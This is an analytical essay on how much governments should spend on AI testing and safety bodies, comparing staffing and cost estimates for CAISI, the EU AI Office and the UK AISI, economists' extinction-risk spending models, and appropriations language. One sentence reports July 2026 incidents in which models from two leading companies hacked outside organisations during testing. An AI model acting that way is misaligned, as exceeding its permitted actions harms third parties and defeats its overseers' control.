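The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger body called CAISI+. It would employ 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year to run. The Institute for Progress gives no separate set-up cost for its version.

Most of the difference seems to come from two additions to the task list. CAISI+ would give emergency assessments directly to the president and the National Security Council, with its director as their principal adviser on AI risks. CAISI+ would also hold copies of models on its own computers, because some evaluations need full access to a model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model, so the memo calls for a core facility cut off from outside networks and able to resist attacks by hostile states. According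 to the memo, no existing data centre or AI company is that secure, so some of the set-up money would have to fund research into how to build such a facility.

The memo cites a proposal for a testing cluster of 128 to 512 advanced processors, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one of its Llama models. At $50,000 each, 512 processors would cost about $26 million, or a tenth to a sixth of the set-up estimate. Most of the rest would presumably pay for the building and its security.

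Staff account for only part of the running costs, too. Employing 80 to 150 technical staff, plus one support worker for every six of them, would cost $43–80 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rates, including overhead, contracts and ordinary computing. That leaves $24–75 million of the annual budget for everything else, such as running the secure facility and funding research on alignment and control.

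| | Institute for Progress, equipped | Federation of American Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 184 posts in all | 80 to 150 technical staff |
| Annual cost | $84 million | $67–155 million |
| Set-up cost | None given | $155–275 million |
| Annual cost with set-up spread over five years | $84 million | $98–210 million |

The two estimates overlap on running costs alone, but not once set-up is included. A government choosing between them must first decide whether its testers need the model's weights. If developers run the model on their own machines and give testers access over a network, as they can for many capability tests, the government can build the secure facility later. The Federation of American Scientists memo allows for this, and suggests that CAISI+ begin with the Department of Energy's existing classified computers and build in stages. But a secure facility takes years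 to design and build, so a government that waits until a test requires one would have to do without it for some time. In the memo's timetable, construction begins only 12 to 18 months after the start.

### Counting posts in Brussels

Pour Demain estimates the EU's needs in staff rather than money, and says it will take at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Christoph reports that the think tank found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for its coming enforcement work, but does not give the calculation behind the 160. Without knowing how many people the estimate allows per model or per task, readers cannot adjust it as they can the American estimates. It may well be right, but it carries less weight for that reason.

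Comparing it with the office's present staff takes some care, because published counts cover different groups:

| Who is counted | People | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | 125 | Late 2025 |
| Whole AI Office | More than 140 | 2026 |
| AI Safety unit | 36, or more than 40 | 2026 |
| Safety and compliance units | 71 | August 2026 |
| The same two units with all planned posts filled | About 110 | End of 2027 |
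| Pour Demain's recommendation for model supervision | At least 160 | 2030 |

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the first count and notes that it was just short of the office's goal of 140 full-time posts. Virkkunen's later answer to Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández, suggests that the office has since reached that goal. But the goal covers the whole office, not just model supervision.

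Virkkunen put the safety unit alone at more than 40 staff, while The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put it at 36 in July. The difference may be due to timing or to who counts as staff. Figures for planned recruitment also differ slightly. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, gives 38 additional people and Politis gives about 40, though these are probably the same posts.

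If the Commission fills all these posts and nobody leaves, it will still need about 50 more people to reach 160, or about 16 a year from 2028 to 2030. The gap is probably wider, because Pour Demain's figure covers only the supervision of general-purpose models. The compliance unit also deals with the rest of the AI Act, so not all of the 110 would count towards the 160.

Outside help narrows the gap a little. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts now supports the Commission's supervision, and the office has finally found its chief scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* also describes a €9.08 million Commission tender for contractors to help assess the risks of general-purpose models. That is more than the $7.1 million a year for contracts and grants in the equipped CAISI budget, though the tender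 may cover several years. None of the staff counts include contractors, so a body can have more people working for it than its count shows.

Headcount is also a poor guide to budget because pay differs between institutions. At the rates used for CAISI, 160 posts would cost about $56 million a year before overhead, contracts and computing. At the AI Office's advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with the same multiplier of 1.8, they would cost $16–35 million. The lower pay saves money only if the office can hire the people it needs, and its experience so far is not encouraging.

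### Who decides what is on the list

A task-based estimate depends on someone's choice of tasks, so it is not a purely technical finding. The Institute for Progress itself points out that the Action Plan uses "should" rather than "shall" when it assigns tasks to agencies. The administration could drop a task at any time, which would lower the mandate minimum without making CAISI more efficient. Removing the fourth workstream, for example, would save $13–15 million a year, depending on how many support staff went with it.

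Budget requests for the centre have already changed with the politics around it. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) welcomed President Biden's proposal of $50 million for the centre, which was then the AI Safety Institute and had a different mandate. The White House request for 2027 is little more than half that, although models have become far more capable since.

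This criticism is fair to make of anyone who presents $84 million as the cost of AI safety, but it is weaker against the method itself, because a priced list of tasks shows ministers what each choice would save. Without one, they might cut a budget by a third and leave staff to decide which tasks to neglect.

The more awkward problem is that a list gives little indication of how much of each task to do. An instruction to evaluate frontier models for national security risks does not specify how many models to evaluate, how often or how thoroughly. In Europe, the AI Office's tasks are set by law, but the law does not settle this either. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, explains that the office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models and also prepares codes of practice and guidelines. But the office can choose how actively to enforce. Christoph explains that it could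 ask every company that signed the code of practice to show how it is keeping its commitments, or it could wait for a specific failure. Both approaches are lawful, but the first needs many more people.

Once a government has decided which models to test and for which risks, the minimum number of attempts and tokens needed for a reliable result is largely a scientific question. How many models to cover and how soon after release to test them are policy decisions, which any budget estimate should make explicit.

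### Whether the authors want a bigger body

All three estimates come from organisations that argue for more capacity. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to be better prepared for advances in AI, and it consulted professional evaluators. The federation's memo was written by a fellow on a six-month, part-time programme that helps people turn their policy ideas into practice. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but nobody with an interest in a low figure has produced a comparably detailed estimate.

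The estimates are not independent of one another either. The institute used AISI as a benchmark for staffing, and the federation's memo cites AISI's initial funding for context. The $84 million for CAISI is close to AISI's 2025/26 budget of £66 million (about $89 million), but because of this shared reference point, the similarity doesn't independently confirm what a serious testing body costs. AISI's size came from a British political decision, and an error in that decision could carry over into both American estimates.

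Some of the comparisons are stronger evidence that a government can afford the money than that it needs to spend it. The institute notes that $84 million would buy one F-35 fighter. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to its centre as the United Kingdom does. But testing a given model costs about the same whichever country does it, so a larger government does not need a proportionally larger testing body.

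On the other hand, several assumptions lower the institute's estimate. It assigned few staff to work on backdoors and resistance to attack, although it thought this research could use many more before returns diminished. Its computing budget is low, judging by AISI's findings. It also assumed that other departments would share the work of building tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so taxpayers would still pay those costs, but outside CAISI's budget.

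The best remedy would be an independent check of the staffing assumptions. The federation's memo proposes a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, after three years. A check before the money is committed would be more useful to the appropriators, and it would be cheap because the American estimate already sets out most of its assumptions.

### Work that others already do

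AI companies test their own models, often with more staff and computing power than any government has, so a finance ministry might ask why it should pay for the same tests again. The Institute for Progress largely accepts this point for general capabilities, such as mathematics or coding. It thinks industry already measures these very well, and gives them few posts in either version of CAISI. It would still have the centre run and review some of these tests as an independent evaluator.

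The case for public testing is stronger where companies lack the information or incentive to do the tests themselves. A company has no access to classified data on nuclear weapons, and little reason to search a competitor's model for backdoors. A developer that wants to release a model also has a stake in the results of its own safety tests. The incidents of July 2026, in which models from two leading companies hacked outside organisations during testing, suggest that companies do not always contain their tests well. A government could save money by checking a sample of company results instead of repeating all of them, provided it can choose the sample and see the records.

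Avoiding duplication within government may be the larger saving. The institute observes that much of CAISI's work now overlaps with the AI work of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. If staff there already do the work of some of the 184 posts, the new money needed is less than the gap between $15 million and $84 million. An estimate that starts from tasks should subtract the people who already do them, which this one does not do explicitly.

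The EU has the opposite problem because it divides the work among many authorities. Staff in the 160 posts would supervise general-purpose models for the Commission, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points, according to Marcelin. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that these authorities also need experts in AI agents, who are even scarcer than other AI specialists. An estimate for the AI Office alone therefore leaves out much of the cost of EU enforcement.

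### How quickly the list goes out of date

Both documents behind the CAISI estimate date from the summer of 2025. The executive order of June 2026 has since provided for developers to give the government early access to new models. If developers do so, CAISI could face a series of tests with deadlines of 30 days or less, which would require more staff at busy times than the same number of tests spread over a year. The institute similarly complains that officials prepared the White House request for 2027 before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

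The EU's list has also grown. In a late 2024 article carried by the European Business Review, Axel Voss called for more than 200 staff, when the Commission had promised 80 additional people. A year later, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which has since given the office two more groups of AI systems to supervise. The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers in AI companies, and businesses that build on other companies' models. Nobody can know in advance how many complaints will arrive, so the office can only forecast how many staff it will need to handle them.

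A government can deal with some of this by repeating the estimate in each budget round. The arithmetic takes an afternoon once the unit costs are public. Changing the number of permanent staff every year would be far more disruptive, especially for bodies that take months to hire. It would make more sense to set the core staff for several years, recalculate the computing budget each year from the planned tests, and keep some contract money uncommitted for tasks not on the list. In the equipped CAISI budget, contracts and computing together come to less than $13 million, so a reserve to cover a fivefold rise in computing costs would have to be added to the $84 million.

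## Estimating the budget from the harm to be avoided

A priced list of tasks shows what a testing body would cost, but not whether its work is worth the money. Some economists instead put a value on the harm that AI might cause, ask how far spending would reduce it, and look for the point where another dollar of prevention would avoid less than a dollar of harm. The budgets they arrive at are thousands of times larger than those in the previous section.

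### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

The best-known estimate of this kind is by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The basic argument takes only a few steps:

1. American agencies value a saved life at about $10 million when they write safety rules.
2. AI might kill everyone, with a probability of perhaps 1% over the next two decades.
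3. Removing that risk would be worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. This is more than a year's GDP per head, which is about $85,000.
4. Over twenty years, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP, which the paper rounds down to 5%.
5. The amount then has to be adjusted for how well the spending works. If it could remove only half of the risk, it would be worth at most half as much.

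The $10 million comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, not from pricing any particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The calculation leaves out future generations, so it doesn't depend on any view about the value of people not yet born.

Jones compares the result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States, facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity. The comparison shows that a country will accept large losses to save lives, but Jones acknowledges that it doesn't show 4% was the right amount.

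The 1% risk is the hardest of these figures to defend or refute. Jones treats it as cautious because a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari reports several criticisms of that survey, including that the wording of its questions reflects the concerns of people already worried about extinction. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that even a superintelligent AI with no regard for people would often do better by taxing them or trading with them than by destroying them. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI or escape to a rival one, and the AI cares little about its future income. That would be a reason to lower the 1%, but it too comes from a model, not from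 observing such systems.

### What the spending buys

To get from a value to a budget, Jones needs to know how much risk each dollar removes. The model assumes that

remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^Y]

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and Y is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness parameter, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. The baseline sets δ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half, with ten years in which to spend before the danger arrives. So the first year's worth of GDP halves the removable risk, the next halves what is left, and so on.

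The model then finds the share of GDP at which the benefit of a little more safety equals the value of the consumption given up. Some of its results are:

| Case | Share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
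| A life valued at $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation counted as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Since nobody knows the true parameters, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2% and values of ξ from 0 to 0.99. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them, which is the source of the paper's main conclusion. It was zero in 33%, where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

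One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. That is about 3,700 times the $84 million estimate for an equipped CAISI.

### A problem with the units

These shares are too high by the argument's own standards. In the baseline case, the country spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person, to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person.

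The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The equation for risk counts ten years of spending, whereas the equation for cost counts the consumption lost in only one. Both equations should cover the same ten years. Correcting the cost has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten, so the corrected shares for larger risks can be read off the published results:

| Initial risk | Published share of GDP | Share with all ten years of costs counted |
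|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | None given | 8.3% |
| 10% | None given | 15.8% |

With the other baseline values unchanged, spending is worth its cost only when the risk is above about 2.4%. At a risk of 1%, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the proportion of random runs with an optimal share of zero would rise from a third to well over half.

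The correction matters because the argument's appeal is that it should hold even if the risk is only 1%. It still holds at the survey medians of 5% or 10%, though those estimates are not limited to the next ten years. The zero-spending results also depend on assuming that halving the removable risk takes a full year of GDP, about $31 trillion. If the first few billion dollars reduce the risk much more than the model assumes, some spending is worthwhile even at a 1% risk. The model therefore can't determine the budget without evidence of how much that early spending would reduce the risk.

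### The price of removing the risk entirely

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach an even higher figure with a different method in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first released in 2025. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They imagine that AI takes over all economically important decisions and makes the economy grow by 5 to 40% a year. They then ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to be certain that this goes well instead of risking extinction.

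Their low-risk case has a 1% chance of extinction at the moment of the takeover and, if humanity survives, another 1% chance 50 years later. To avoid both risks, people would give up at least 12% of their consumption, the figure for slow growth and people who care relatively little about the future. The figure rises to 25% with growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, and reaches 98% with the fastest growth and very patient people.

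For the immediate risk alone, their equations reduce to

share of consumption = 1 − exp[−p × (ln C + g/ρ)]

where p is the risk, C is today's consumption as a multiple of the level needed to survive, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. The term g/ρ explains why the answers grow so large: extinction would cost people a future far richer than the present. A 1% risk with growth and discounting both at 5% gives a share of 11%.

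However, most of that 11% comes from ln C, and the value of C is questionable. The published figures require C to be about 47,000. If that represents annual consumption of $47,000, the calculation implies that a person could survive on a dollar a year. Raising the survival level to $500 a year cuts the share from 11% to about 5%. That is still a large share to pay every year, but the change shows that "at least 10%" is not a general lower bound.

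Another reason Growiec and Prettner consider their estimate conservative is that it uses logarithmic utility, under which extra wealth always adds a fair amount to wellbeing. Most studies of how people handle risk suggest that the value of extra wealth falls faster than this. With their preferred setting, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, society should not build such an AI unless the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%.

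The most important assumption for a budget is that the payment removes the risk entirely. The calculation has no equivalent of ξ, so its result is the most people would pay for a guarantee, which no laboratory or government agency offers. A programme that removed a tenth of the immediate 1% risk would justify roughly a tenth of the payment, or a little over 1% of consumption in the 11% case. The calculation gives no figure for a programme whose effect is unknown.

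### The 37% rule

Economists studying computer security asked earlier how much of an expected loss a firm should spend to prevent it. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb modelled a firm that could lose a known sum if someone broke into its data. The firm's expected loss is that sum multiplied by the probability of a break-in. They proved that, for two broad classes of function relating spending to that probability, the firm should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of its expected loss.

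A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose that each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion, and that the first dollar reduces the expected loss by m dollars. The firm should stop when another dollar of protection saves only a dollar, which happens when

spending / expected loss = ln(m) / m

If m is 1 or less, even the first dollar doesn't pay for itself, so the firm should spend nothing. The ratio peaks at 37% when m is about 2.7, then falls to 23% when m is 10 and to less than 5% when m is 100. Large budgets thus make sense only when protection works moderately well. If a little money removes most of the danger, more spending can't reduce it much further, so high stakes alone don't imply a high budget.

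The removable risk in Jones's model falls in exactly this way, so the rule applies. Removing all of it would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the baseline case, and 37% of that is about 22% of a year's GDP, or 2.2% a year for ten years. The published answer adds up to 158% of a year's GDP, which is further evidence of the units problem. For the simpler argument, the rule lowers the ceiling from $100,000 per person to about $37,000, which would be around 2% of GDP a year over twenty years.

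Later mathematicians extended the result to many more functions. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the usual condition is that the probability of a breach is log-convex in spending. Roughly, this means that each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by no larger a proportion than the last one did. Examples cited in *Investing in Cybersecurity* show that when the condition fails, optimal spending can exceed 37% of the expected loss. In some cases it approaches the whole expected loss.

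The 37% rule may well fail for AI safety. An evaluation funded below its technical minimum gives no reliable answer, so the first part of the money may achieve almost nothing and the next part a great deal. The same can be true of research. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024) that some problems may need breakthroughs. If a solution takes $5 billion of work and $4 billion leads nowhere, a government should fund all of it or none, and the 37% rule doesn't show which is better.

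The other conditions are also doubtful for catastrophes. The rule assumes an investor who is indifferent between a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. That is reasonable for a firm with many small risks, but less so for a country facing its own destruction. The investor also has to know the expected loss. Estimates of extinction risk differ by several orders of magnitude, so 37% of the expected loss would vary just as widely.

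The rule is more useful for serious harms that fall short of extinction. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of an AI-assisted cyberattack causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, and the rule would cap spending on all forms of protection, including software repairs and training for network staff as well as evaluation, at about $1.8 billion. An $84 million testing centre would pay for itself if it lowered the probability from 5% to just over 4.9%. These numbers are invented, but a finance ministry could replace them with estimates based on past attacks, which it can't do for extinction.

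### Whether the money would lower the risk

People can value safety highly without knowing how to buy it. Jones chose the range for ξ to cover almost every possibility and did not estimate it from any research programme. Lashkari similarly notes that people knew what they were paying for during the pandemic, while with AI even the nature of the investment is unclear. Most of the measures that experts propose would also affect how fast companies develop AI, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from the cost of slower progress.

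Evaluation reduces harm less directly than most safety measures, because it helps only if a test reveals something new, a developer or government acts on the result, and the action works. Suppose a risk is 1%, tests would reveal its cause in one case out of five, someone would act on half of those warnings, and half of those actions would succeed. Evaluation would then remove 5% of the risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.95%. If the authorities ignored or suppressed every warning, evaluation would remove none of the risk, however good the tests were. A budget for CAISI is therefore worth more if officials can use and publish its findings.

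The sums also look far too large for the field to absorb. At the Institute for Progress's estimated cost per post, 1% of American GDP would fund about 680,000 posts. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022, though they expect the number has grown. Testing bodies already struggle to fill a few dozen technical posts, so such a sudden increase would mostly raise salaries or pay for weak projects.

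Economists have several answers to this. One is that they have allowed for failure, since a third of the published runs recommend spending nothing. Another is that the direction of the result matters more than its size. Jones told Gilson he couldn't give the exact figure, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight on future generations, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

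Working backwards from the budget gives this reply some force. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending $84 million is worthwhile if it saves an average of 8.4 lives. In a country of 340 million people, a centre with that annual budget would break even if each year's work lowered the probability of everyone dying by about 1 in 40 million. Someone who believes the risk is 1% would only have to think that the centre could reduce it by one part in 400,000.

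But this test is too easy to pass. Almost any project connected to AI safety could claim an effect of 1 in 40 million, and nobody could check the claim. The test is little help in choosing between a budget of $84 million and one of $840 million, or between a testing centre and research grants. It does suggest that CAISI's $15 million is unlikely to be too much, provided the centre does some good. To justify hundreds of billions, economists would need evidence that the last of those billions still reduces the risk.

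Not all the money has to go on salaries, which partly answers the worry about absorption. The 4% of GDP in the Covid comparison was lost output, not a public budget, and slower AI development would also mean lost output. Buying computing power is another way to spend large amounts quickly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that gives 50% of its computing power to making its AI more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. A regulator then has the company move some of the customers' share to safety, mostly early on, and customers lose about two months of service. The modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Taking computing power from capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

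Gan stresses that these figures describe a scenario based on judgements about risk and are not estimates of real probabilities. As with ξ, the effect of safety research on risk is an assumption. Still, the model identifies a cost that never appears in a government budget, because a regulator could shift computing towards safety without an appropriation.

Governments pay far less to avoid extinction than $10 million a life would imply. Chevalier (2025) looks at asteroid defence in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the Stanford paper. The United States has spent about $3 billion, by a generous count, on learning to find and deflect asteroids. A rough guess is that this lowered the chance of an impact devastating the country by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the value Jones uses for the same ten-year horizon. At that lower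 value, the $84 million centre would have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 3 million a year.

Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, and offers several explanations for the low spending on asteroids. People may not see extinction as equal to the sum of individual deaths, or may find small probabilities hard to judge. Each country may also hope that another will pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Free-riding would make actual budgets a poor guide to what safety is worth, but if people really do value extinction differently, that would undermine the first step of the argument. Even so, the United States spent roughly $300 million on asteroid defence in 2025, twenty times CAISI's budget. NASA puts the risk of an impact that might end civilisation at 1 in 700,000 a year.

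A government that is unsure how well safety spending works could reasonably start with an amount the field can absorb and use part of it to find out. In the Stanford model, the country can't do this because it picks one level of spending for the whole period. Lashkari suggests a version in which information arrives over time. Early spending would then also show whether a larger budget is worthwhile.

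### Fixed shares as shortcuts

Because neither the risk nor the effect of spending is known, some proposals skip this calculation and set safety funding as a share of something else. The most prominent, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, calls on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper describes this as comparable to their spending on AI capabilities. At one third, that is true only if another third goes to something other than safety or capabilities, since capabilities would otherwise get twice as much as safety.

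The fraction reflects a view about priorities, not an estimate of what the research would cost or achieve. The same article acknowledges that technical work may not solve the problems in time. Still, the fraction would produce large sums. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025. A third of that alone is about $1.4 billion, 16 times the estimate for an equipped CAISI.

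For a government, the result depends heavily on what counts as AI research. A country that buys a large supercomputer for its scientists would owe its safety programme more money the same year, even though the cost of testing a frontier model hadn't changed. A country that funds almost no AI research could meet the rule with a very small testing body. Officials could also meet it by relabelling existing projects as safety work. Even without such incentives, safety research is hard to separate from other AI research, because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which tries to measure the share from companies' research output, warns that its measure may have only a dubious connection to what it is meant to capture.

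Computing is easier to count than research budgets, so newer proposals set a share of computing instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to use a certain percentage of their computing for safety research, preferably in a transparent way. Gan recounts that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, over four years. The choice of base matters here too, because a promise tied to the computing of 2023 becomes a smaller share of the total as a company buys more. Growiec and Prettner note that OpenAI has since dismantled the team responsible for that work.

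Other comparisons are with a foreign government's spending. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States would need to spend $850 million a year to match the British share of government spending, but it does not show how it calculated this. Rough national totals give a much lower figure. The British public sector spends around £1.35 trillion a year, so AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of it. The same fraction of the roughly $7 trillion US federal budget is $340 million.

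The answer changes with the totals used:

| Basis of comparison | British total | American total | Equivalent of £66 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending, federal only for the US | £1.35 trillion | $7 trillion | $340 million |
| Public spending at all levels | £1.35 trillion | $11 trillion | $540 million |
| GDP | £3 trillion | $31 trillion | $680 million |

The middle row compares the same kinds of spending, because the British total includes local government and the federal budget leaves out most state and local spending. All three results are below $850 million. A federal budget of $7 trillion would produce that figure only if British spending were about £540 billion. That is close to the day-to-day budgets of government departments, which exclude state pensions, most welfare benefits and debt interest, so the institute may have compared part of British spending with all of American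 federal spending. The extra £120 million that AISI received in October 2026 would raise all three results by an amount that depends on how many years it covers.

Even $340 million is four times what the institute's listed tasks would cost, because the cost of testing a model doesn't rise with the national budget.

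## Spending targets and spending floors

A government that accepts an estimate of what its testers need still has to decide what kind of funding commitment to make. Two governments that each state a figure of £60 million a year may have made quite different commitments, and the difference matters to anyone planning hiring several years ahead.

### What the terms mean

Let x be the amount of spending, staff or output in a given year.

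- A target is a level that x should reach by a stated date. The government meets it if x is at least that high on that date, whatever happened in the years before.
- A floor is a level below which x may not fall in any year of a stated period.
- A ceiling is the most that a body may spend on a purpose.
- A baseline is the level from which people measure a rise or a cut. It commits nobody to anything.

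The choice of baseline can decide whether a budget counts as a cut. AISI had £66 million in 2025/26 and was due to receive £60 million in 2026/27. That is a cut of 9% in cash terms, or 11% after adjusting for 2% inflation. But DSIT said in a footnote that the money reflected planned activity "to maintain current operations", and by that baseline there is no cut.

AI budget documents rarely use the words "target" and "floor" as a pair, so applying them to those documents takes some interpretation. A clearer example from outside AI is EPSCoR, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme for states that receive little federal research money. According to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025), the Senate's proposal for 2026 set a floor of $255 million for EPSCoR and a ceiling of $750,000 for each state's office. NSF was also supposed to work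 towards funding targets set in an earlier law, with 17% of its research money going to these states as far as practicable.

Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that the final deal gave EPSCoR $250 million. So the floor proposed by one chamber was a bargaining position, and the final deal left it out.

### An American floor with a ceiling inside it

For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, including "up to" $10 million to expand the work through CAISI. Both phrases come from one paragraph of an explanatory statement, which tells agencies how to divide their money, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*.

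NIST could therefore give CAISI nothing and still comply, as long as it spent $55 million on other AI work. If it gave CAISI the full $10 million, it would have to spend at least $45 million on the rest. The floor protects NIST's AI research in general, but not frontier model testing. Writing "no less than" in both places would have protected CAISI without raising the total.

Appropriators can write much tighter protections, as they did for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres overseen by NIST that advise smaller manufacturers. The same explanatory statement directs NIST to make awards at least as large as in 2024 and to send at least 85% of the money directly to the centres. It also bars the use of funds even to plan a reduction in the number of active centres. This last rule sets a floor on capacity, and AI testers have no comparable protection.

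The $55 million is an instruction about how to use part of NIST's science appropriation, which totals about $1.25 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* explains that the executive branch generally may not spend more or less than Congress appropriates, or spend the money on something else. An appropriation is therefore both a floor and a ceiling, but here that applies to the whole science account rather than to the $55 million.

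Such instructions usually lack legal force because neither chamber votes on the explanatory statement and the president does not sign it (Stiff 2021, *Regular Appropriations Acts*). In one case, Congress appropriated $500,000 for the FBI to review its response to the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and the explanatory statement included an instruction to report the findings. When campaigners sued over gaps in the report, a court found that the FBI had no legal duty to write one.

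An act can, however, make part of the explanatory statement binding by referring to it. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2008 that agencies had to follow provisions that an act referred to in this way. The 2026 act has a general clause, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), that gives the explanatory statement the same effect as one from a conference committee, where the two chambers settle their differences. But a conference statement isn't law either, so this clause alone probably doesn't make the $55 million legally binding.

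In practice, agencies rarely ignore the committees that will write their next budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee text also creates some procedural obstacles to cuts. Agencies need the committees' approval before they reduce or redirect money for any programme that the statement mentions, and if the House and Senate committees disagree, the change counts as unapproved. An agency planning layoffs must give 45 days' notice. These rules give CAISI some protection, but the only figure stated for it is a maximum, so it is hard to say what would count as a reduction.

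An annual floor also protects funding for less than a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, President Trump signed the act on 23 January 2026, almost four months after the fiscal year began. NIST then had a known figure for just over eight months, until the next fiscal year.

### A higher ceiling and no floor

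In the next year's proposal, the wording matters as much as the amount. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for CAISI in 2027, 50% more than the year before. Transformer later reported the committee's ceiling as $20 million, so the committee may have changed the figure in between. The committee's section on NIST sets no overall floor for AI work, although it does set one for quantum research, at "not less than" its 2026 level.

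The committee would cut NIST's science account by a fifth, to $1 billion. Excluding projects that lawmakers assign to outside institutions, funding for NIST's own science would fall by about 14%, from $844 million to $725 million. Quantum research would be exempt, so the cut would fall more heavily on the remaining programmes, which include AI. CAISI would also have to use part of its $15 million for a new grant programme on the security and location of AI chips. If NIST spent $5 million on those grants, CAISI would have no more for its existing work than in 2026.

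Supporters of the centre have tended to treat its maximum funding as a minimum. In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the House appropriators that Congress had "allocated" $10 million to CAISI the previous year, and asked Congress to maintain and increase the funding. Treating $10 million as a baseline is a sensible way to negotiate, but it overstates what Congress had promised. The letter also named no target. One signatory, the Institute for Progress, published its $84 million estimate the same year, and a figure like that would have let readers measure how far Congress fell short.

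### What the British plan promises

AISI's settlement of £60 million a year, which looks firmer because it covers four years, is best described as a published baseline. It isn't a floor, because DSIT remains free to move the money, or a target, because the budget doesn't grow towards anything. It wasn't a strict ceiling either, as the chancellor later added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't state what period the extra money covers.

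Of the nine organisations and programmes that DSIT listed in the plan, only AISI and the contribution to EU programmes were due to receive less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The EU contribution falls partly because a temporary guarantee scheme is ending. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research, receives stronger support. Its allocation rises from £184 million to £400 million over the same period, and DSIT adds in a footnote that it would look for chances to increase the allocation every year. In AISI's footnote, DSIT mentions only maintaining what AISI already does.

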